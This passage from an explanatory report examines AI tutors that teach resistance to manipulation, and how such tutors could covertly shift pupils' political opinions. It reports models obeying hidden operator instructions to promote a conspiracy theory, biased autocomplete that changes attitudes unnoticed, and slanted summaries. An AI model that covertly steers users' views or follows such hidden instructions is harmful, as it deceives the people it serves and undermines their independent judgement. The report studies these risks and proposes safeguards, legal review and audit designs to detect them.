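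Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the notes, so the percentages are approximate. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% recorded something about the person's state of mind, usually a wish or goal. One example describes a user's fear of failure when making big career decisions. In the study, 35% of participants had notes about their health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless a user asks.

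Neither study tested whether such notes make an AI more persuasive. In the large political experiments described earlier, personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point, but those profiles contained opinions and demographic details. A record of practice debates would be more useful to a manipulator because it would show which arguments each pupil couldn't answer and which ones changed their mind.

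### Instructions from whoever runs the tutor

A company, school authority or government can give an AI tutor instructions that pupils never see. Three of the four newer models that Costello and colleagues tested usually followed an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory, so models would probably be even more likely to follow a subtler instruction to favour one side of a policy debate.

A tutor with such instructions wouldn't have to argue to influence students. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University asked people to write about issues such as the death penalty while an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved towards the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.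 Scientific American reports that most participants didn't notice the influence, and that warning them before or after the task didn't help.

Suggested replies are common in tutoring software, and the Tennessee pupils often clicked on them instead of typing their own. A tutor that offers three possible answers to a political question makes those opinions easier to express than others.

The result seems to conflict with the eight-week trial in which covert persuasion barely changed views on basic income, but the subject rarely came up in that trial. Pupils writing about a disputed issue with a tutor's help are thinking about it the whole time, as Williams-Ceci's participants were.

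### Safeguards in the lessons

The accuracy instruction is the best-tested safeguard and takes almost no effort to add. It reduces steering but does not prevent it, and it offers no protection if an operator removes it.

An AI tutor can avoid the most direct form of influence by teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques instead of teaching positions, because it then never has to say which policy is right. Earlier trials showed that games and videos can teach this skill, but they didn't measure whether the lessons changed people's politics. Lessons on techniques also need examples, which could be slanted.

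A slant is easier to find in fixed lessons than in conversations with an AI tutor. The game Bad News follows a decision tree, so an inspector can read every line a player might see. Wardle and colleagues point out that researchers usually give a language model only a short set of instructions and can't predict how the conversation will develop, and they call for greater openness about those instructions. Publishing the instructions would reveal any order to favour one party, but not a bias the model acquired in training.

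Fixed text seems to be enough for known rumours, as the election study suggested, but it can't give pupils practice in responding to unexpected replies. One compromise would be to publish the explanations and examples in advance and use the AI only for practice.

Balanced political examples are so far mainly a proposal, and it's not obvious what balance means. If one party has used a technique more often, taking an equal number of examples from each party gives a false picture, while realistic numbers will look biased to that party's supporters. Invented parties would avoid this problem, though pupils might find it harder to recognise the technique in real politics.

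Asking an AI to fix the balance may not work either. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), 176 conservatives read original news articles and versions an AI had rewritten to remove slant, and they didn't see significantly less anti-conservative bias in the rewritten ones. So reviewers from different parties should check the examples themselves.

Nobody has yet tested the separate attacker and coach that Szabó and colleagues suggested. The arrangement would let the attacker argue hard without pupils mistaking its views for the tutor's. The correction results from Costello and colleagues offer indirect support, since a separate copy of a model undid the damage. They also suggest that no pupil should leave the lesson before the correction, because a pupil who did would have received only the manipulation.

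Separate chatbots aren't independent if the same company writes the instructions for both. The coach could correct one side's false claims more thoroughly than the other's.

### Limiting data and withdrawing help

An AI tutor can't use or leak records it doesn't keep. For most lessons on manipulation, it needs a record of which exercises a pupil has finished and perhaps which techniques they found difficult, but not their political opinions or the text of their debates. Deleting all transcripts would make audits harder, though, so a school might keep a small sample with names removed and delete the rest.

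Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewords a question before the user sends it. For example, it can turn a statement about needing to quit cannabis into a general question about how to quit. More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The study tested privacy and involved no attempt to persuade the users. The method also suits some lessons better than others, because a pupil practising how to defend an opinion has to reveal it.

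Gradually withdrawing help would limit how long a tutor could influence pupils, although it wouldn't undo anything the tutor had already taught. The tutor might first point out manipulation, then give hints, and finally leave pupils to judge messages alone. The mathematics experiment described earlier supports giving hints instead of answers, but none of the trials of AI trainers in the previous section withdrew help step by step.

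### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

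These bans began to apply in February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, these cover child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so they have little to do with tutors steering students.

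The manipulation ban would probably cover a tutor built to push children towards self-harm or a financial scam. It would be much harder to apply to a tutor that moves pupils a few points towards one party's housing policy, because someone would have to show significant harm. It would be harder still to apply to an accidental slant like the one in GPT-4o's history summaries, because the ban requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

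The Act's rules for education instead treat some systems as high-risk, including those that decide admissions or evaluate what pupils have learned, even when the results only guide further teaching. A tutor that scores pupils and uses the scores to choose their next lesson would probably be high-risk, but one that only holds practice debates might not be.

Providers of high-risk systems have duties that include risk management, data governance and human oversight, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. These duties don't apply yet in education, where an amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

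Schools can't rely on the rules to catch a political slant in a tutor, even after that date. A provider could reasonably treat such a slant as a risk to manage, but the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to measure whether a tutor changes its pupils' opinions.

### An audit of resistance and opinions

An outside audit could measure this directly. It would randomly assign pupils to the AI tutor, a fixed and published lesson on the same techniques, or a lesson on something unrelated. A few weeks later, without any help, all the pupils would give their opinions on a range of political issues, including some the lessons never mentioned. They would then talk to either a manipulative chatbot or an honest one. The audit would produce two main results:

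Resistance gained = shift among untrained pupils − shift among tutored pupils, both after the manipulative chatbot

Opinions moved = average opinion of tutored pupils − average opinion of pupils who had the fixed lesson, both before any chatbot

Suppose the manipulative chatbot moves untrained pupils by 12 points and tutored pupils by 7. The tutor has given its pupils 5 points of resistance. But if, before talking to the chatbot, they were already 3 points closer to one party's positions than pupils who had the fixed lesson, the tutor has also moved their opinions, which an audit measuring only resistance would miss.

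The fixed lesson is the better comparison for measuring changes in opinion because learning about manipulation can change someone's mind for good reasons. A pupil who discovers that a favourite argument was a trick may sensibly drop the opinion that depended on it. If the tutor and the fixed lesson teach the same material, any extra change among the tutor's pupils probably comes from the tutor. The fixed lesson could also be slanted, so reviewers from different political parties would need to check it first.

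A tutor that agrees with everyone could push left-wing pupils further left and right-wing pupils further right without changing the average opinion, so auditors should also check whether opinions have spread further apart. Yazan and colleagues recommend measuring decisions as well, because the chatbot's style changed people's confidence in experts without detectably changing what they decided.

Auditors could test the choice of examples by swapping the party names in otherwise identical invented examples for a random half of the pupils. If the two halves end up with different opinions of the parties, the choice of examples is influencing them.

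The main obstacle is the number of pupils an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, an audit needs about 15.7/d² pupils per group. Asking the same questions before the lessons reduces this number. If answers before and after the lessons have a correlation of 0.8, the audit needs only 36% as many pupils.

| Size of the effect (standard deviations) | Pupils per group, opinions measured once | Pupils per group, measured before and after |
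|---|---|---|
| 0.14, as with GPT-4o's ordinary history summaries | 800 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.034, as in the eight-week covert trial | 13,600 | 4,900 |

These figures assume that each pupil is assigned separately. Assigning whole classes would require more pupils, because classmates influence each other. A large school district could detect a slant like the one in the history summaries, but detecting an effect as small as the covert trial's would probably take a national study.

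An audit like this couldn't run every week, but an operator can change a tutor's instructions overnight. Between audits, inspectors could send the live tutor messages from simulated pupils who differ only in the party they say they support, and compare the replies. This would show what the tutor tells different pupils but not how the replies affect them, so inspectors would do best to use it to decide when to repeat the full audit.
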